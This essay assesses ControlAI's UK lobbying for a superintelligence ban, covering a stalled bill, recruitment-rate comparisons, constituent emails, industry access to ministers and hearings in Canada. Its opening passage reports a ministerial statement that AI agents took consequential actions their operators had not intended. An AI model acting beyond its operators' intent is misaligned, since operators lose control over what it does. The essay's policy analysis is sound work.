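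The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister gave Parliament a written statement on the incidents, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), which said that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators had not intended. The government still refused to support a ban, but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). It repeated the refusal after more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham in support of the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

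### The second reading

The bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November 2026. There appears to be no published report of what happened to it that day.

The bill probably did not get a debate. On these Fridays, the first bill or two usually take up most of the time. When time runs out, the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by calling "Object". The sponsor of a blocked bill then chooses another date. Westminster Brief shows this happening in an earlier session to five bills in a row, including two on vaccine damage and one on mobile homes. The sponsors gave them new dates a week apart.

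A second-homes bill due that day also failed to get through. Its sponsor, Andrew George, said ministers had blocked it, according to ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026). The government had already said it opposed Sobel's bill.

Further evidence comes from a debate that Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead on 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first in the Commons Chamber on regulating advanced AI, which would have been wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill there six days earlier.

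Lake's debate had taken some time to reach the Chamber. By May, the Backbench Business Committee had approved a debate on the risks of advanced AI for Westminster Hall. In October, Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced one for the evening of the 26th. If the November debate was the first in the Chamber, the October one either did not go ahead or took place elsewhere. Lake planned to call for limits on "runaway machine intelligence", a phrase that a Hansard search for "superintelligence" would miss.

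### The comparison with other campaigns

In their post, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns and conclude that its recruitment of parliamentarians was among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. They also recommend giving ControlAI more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

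The 125 signatories include 32 members of devolved legislatures. Other parliamentary campaigns' totals mostly leave out such members, so counting only Westminster signatories gives a fairer comparison.

| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Time taken | Supporters per year | Per year for each member of its parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 | 23 |
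| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6 to 12 |

*The last two columns are calculated from the totals, durations and staff numbers that lgonza's post gives*

ControlAI recruited supporters at a respectable but not exceptional rate, faster than Zero Hour but more slowly than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. Its 93 supporters at Westminster are split almost equally between the two Houses, so it recruited only about 35 MPs a year, well under half as many as the People's Pledge. Per member of parliamentary staff, it recruited at about the same rate as the People's Pledge and Zero Hour.

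ControlAI's rate also depends on the start date. The comparison counts 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that briefings and requests for signatures began in September 2024, and elsewhere that systematic briefing began in November. The rate falls to about 62 a year if counted from November, and to 56 if counted from September.

In fairness to ControlAI, the other campaigns had advantages. A wealthy Labour donor chaired the People's Pledge, Boris Johnson signed it within ten days, and polls already showed 61% support for a referendum. Friends of the Earth mobilised about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and many of those MPs only had to add their names to an early day motion, a formal proposal that the Commons hardly ever debates. Zero Hour started after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency, whereas few legislators anywhere had spoken about extinction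 from AI when ControlAI began.

But ControlAI also started with some advantages. The UK had hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, well-known scientists had already given the warning that ControlAI quotes, and the government had promised to regulate. The post rates both ControlAI's and Zero Hour's requests as a "high" level of commitment, but Zero Hour asked MPs to support a specific bill, while ControlAI's statement called only for regulation that the government had already promised.

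Some of the campaigns compared with ControlAI's are too different for the comparison to be useful. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign (PSC) recruited 1,152 local councillors in two months. According to the post, ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the PSC's 6.8% of councillors. The 8.9% figure appears to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. Including the devolved legislatures brings the total to roughly 1,700 legislators and lowers the share to about 7%.

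### What the signatures can show

The sign-up rate of one in two covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI says it approached all UK lawmakers, and most never met its advisers. Those who did were probably more curious or worried about AI, so the rate would almost certainly have been lower if the rest had also accepted.

In García Martínez's experience, what a meeting was like depended less on the legislator's party than on whether they had studied computer science, worked on problems such as climate change that require countries to cooperate, or had a child in the tech industry. Some of these legislators might have taken an interest in AI safety without meeting her. Sobel, for instance, had heard committee evidence on AI five months before his article appeared on LabourList.

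ControlAI could have run its outreach to all legislators as an experiment by contacting a random half of them six months before the rest and comparing the two groups' speeches and questions during those months. The comparison would have needed to include everyone it contacted, even those who ignored the emails. It would have been imperfect, because supporters talk to their colleagues, but it would have provided much better evidence than a list of supporters.

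García Martínez treats a public signature as better evidence of a legislator's interest than private praise, because politicians are polite in meetings whatever they think, and others can verify a signature. Signing a statement takes a minute, and a legislator can do it to please a visitor, but she argues that early supporters took a real risk because few colleagues had yet signed.

Supporters' later actions are stronger evidence of commitment. Only 11 of the perhaps 46 MPs who had signed the statement by May cosponsored the amendment, but more than 70 people signed the letter to Burnham, which supported an outright ban. If all of them were among the statement's 93 signatories at Westminster, about three-quarters of those signatories had moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. The letter may also have attracted new people, in which case the share would be lower. Comparing the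 two lists of names would show how many people signed both.

The government's language on AI also became more alarmed during 2026, but other causes explain this at least as well as the campaign does. In his evidence to the Liaison Committee, Burnham relied on the AI Security Institute's letter and said that AI able to improve itself had "come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He was answering Liam Byrne MP, whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by early 2026, but nothing in Burnham's account suggests the briefing changed his mind.

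### Emails from constituents

ControlAI also has an online tool that helps people write to their representatives. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used it to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in the US and the UK.

The UK part is much smaller. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and lgonza's post estimates that five to ten parliamentarians signed as a direct result. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two briefings. But emails cost ControlAI very little, so they may still be worth sending. If British users each sent the same number of emails as the average user overall, there were about 1,900 British users, or three per constituency.

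The estimate of five to ten covers only direct effects. García Martínez thinks the emails also made superintelligence more prominent for MPs, which would have helped her get meetings. The trial in Michigan, where calls from constituents changed state legislators' votes, makes this plausible. But the emails increased mainly in the second half of 2025, when signatures were also growing fastest, so the totals don't show how much of the growth came from emails and how much from briefings. ControlAI could compare MPs whose constituents wrote to them with MPs in similar seats who received no emails, though people who write to their MP about AI are probably concentrated in certain kinds of seats.

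### Industry's access to ministers

AI companies were meeting ministers while ControlAI met backbenchers. lgonza and a co-author counted the meetings about AI in official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

| | AI industry and supporters of AI | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related meetings with ministers in all departments | 530 | About 1 |
| Of these, at DSIT, the technology department | 314 | 0 |
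| Organisations with access to ministers | More than 50 | 1 |
| Organisations using outside lobbying firms | 12 | 0 |

Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings at DSIT, more than the 28 held by all non-industry organisations combined. The post gives the ratio of industry to non-industry voices at DSIT as 8.7 to 1. With 28 non-industry meetings, that ratio implies about 244 industry meetings, not 314, and the post does not explain the difference. Industry had much more access on either figure.

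The paper accepts that a minister's meetings with companies are not evidence of undue influence, and that ControlAI mostly sought out backbenchers. Its single ministerial meeting therefore partly reflects its own strategy. MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can count how often companies brief backbenchers. In June 2026 Lord McNally told fellow peers that their briefings for a debate on AI regulation had come from two directions, the first being the tech sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

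Access to ministers matters most for legislation because the government controls the parliamentary time that ControlAI's bill needed. In July 2026, when the Lords asked about AI legislation, a minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth, according to Parallel Parliament. The government had still not introduced the binding rules that ControlAI's signatories had asked for.

Companies do not always use their access to play down the risks. On the weekend before he spoke to the Liaison Committee, Burnham called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Two days later he gave his strongest public warning about AI. The calls may have contributed, but so may the institute's letter, which arrived the same weekend.

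### The hearings in Canada

ControlAI has since used the same approach in other countries. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence.

Hearings are stronger evidence of attention than signatures, because they take up committee time. The witnesses Andrea lists include two people from ControlAI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the researcher David Krueger. All these organisations warn about superintelligence. Andrea's list is not complete, but if the committees heard mainly from such witnesses, they learned little about the case against the warnings.

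ControlAI claims that it caused the hearings, but the only evidence appears to be its own account. The committees may have had other reasons to take up AI, particularly since Hinton and Bengio both work in Canada. Committee records could show who proposed the hearings and when, and whether those members had met ControlAI first.

Results in other countries do not yet show whether the method works reliably. In the US, the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over about the same nine months. Another person was briefing legislators in Germany. Both campaigns are still new, and ControlAI has reported no hearings as a result of either.
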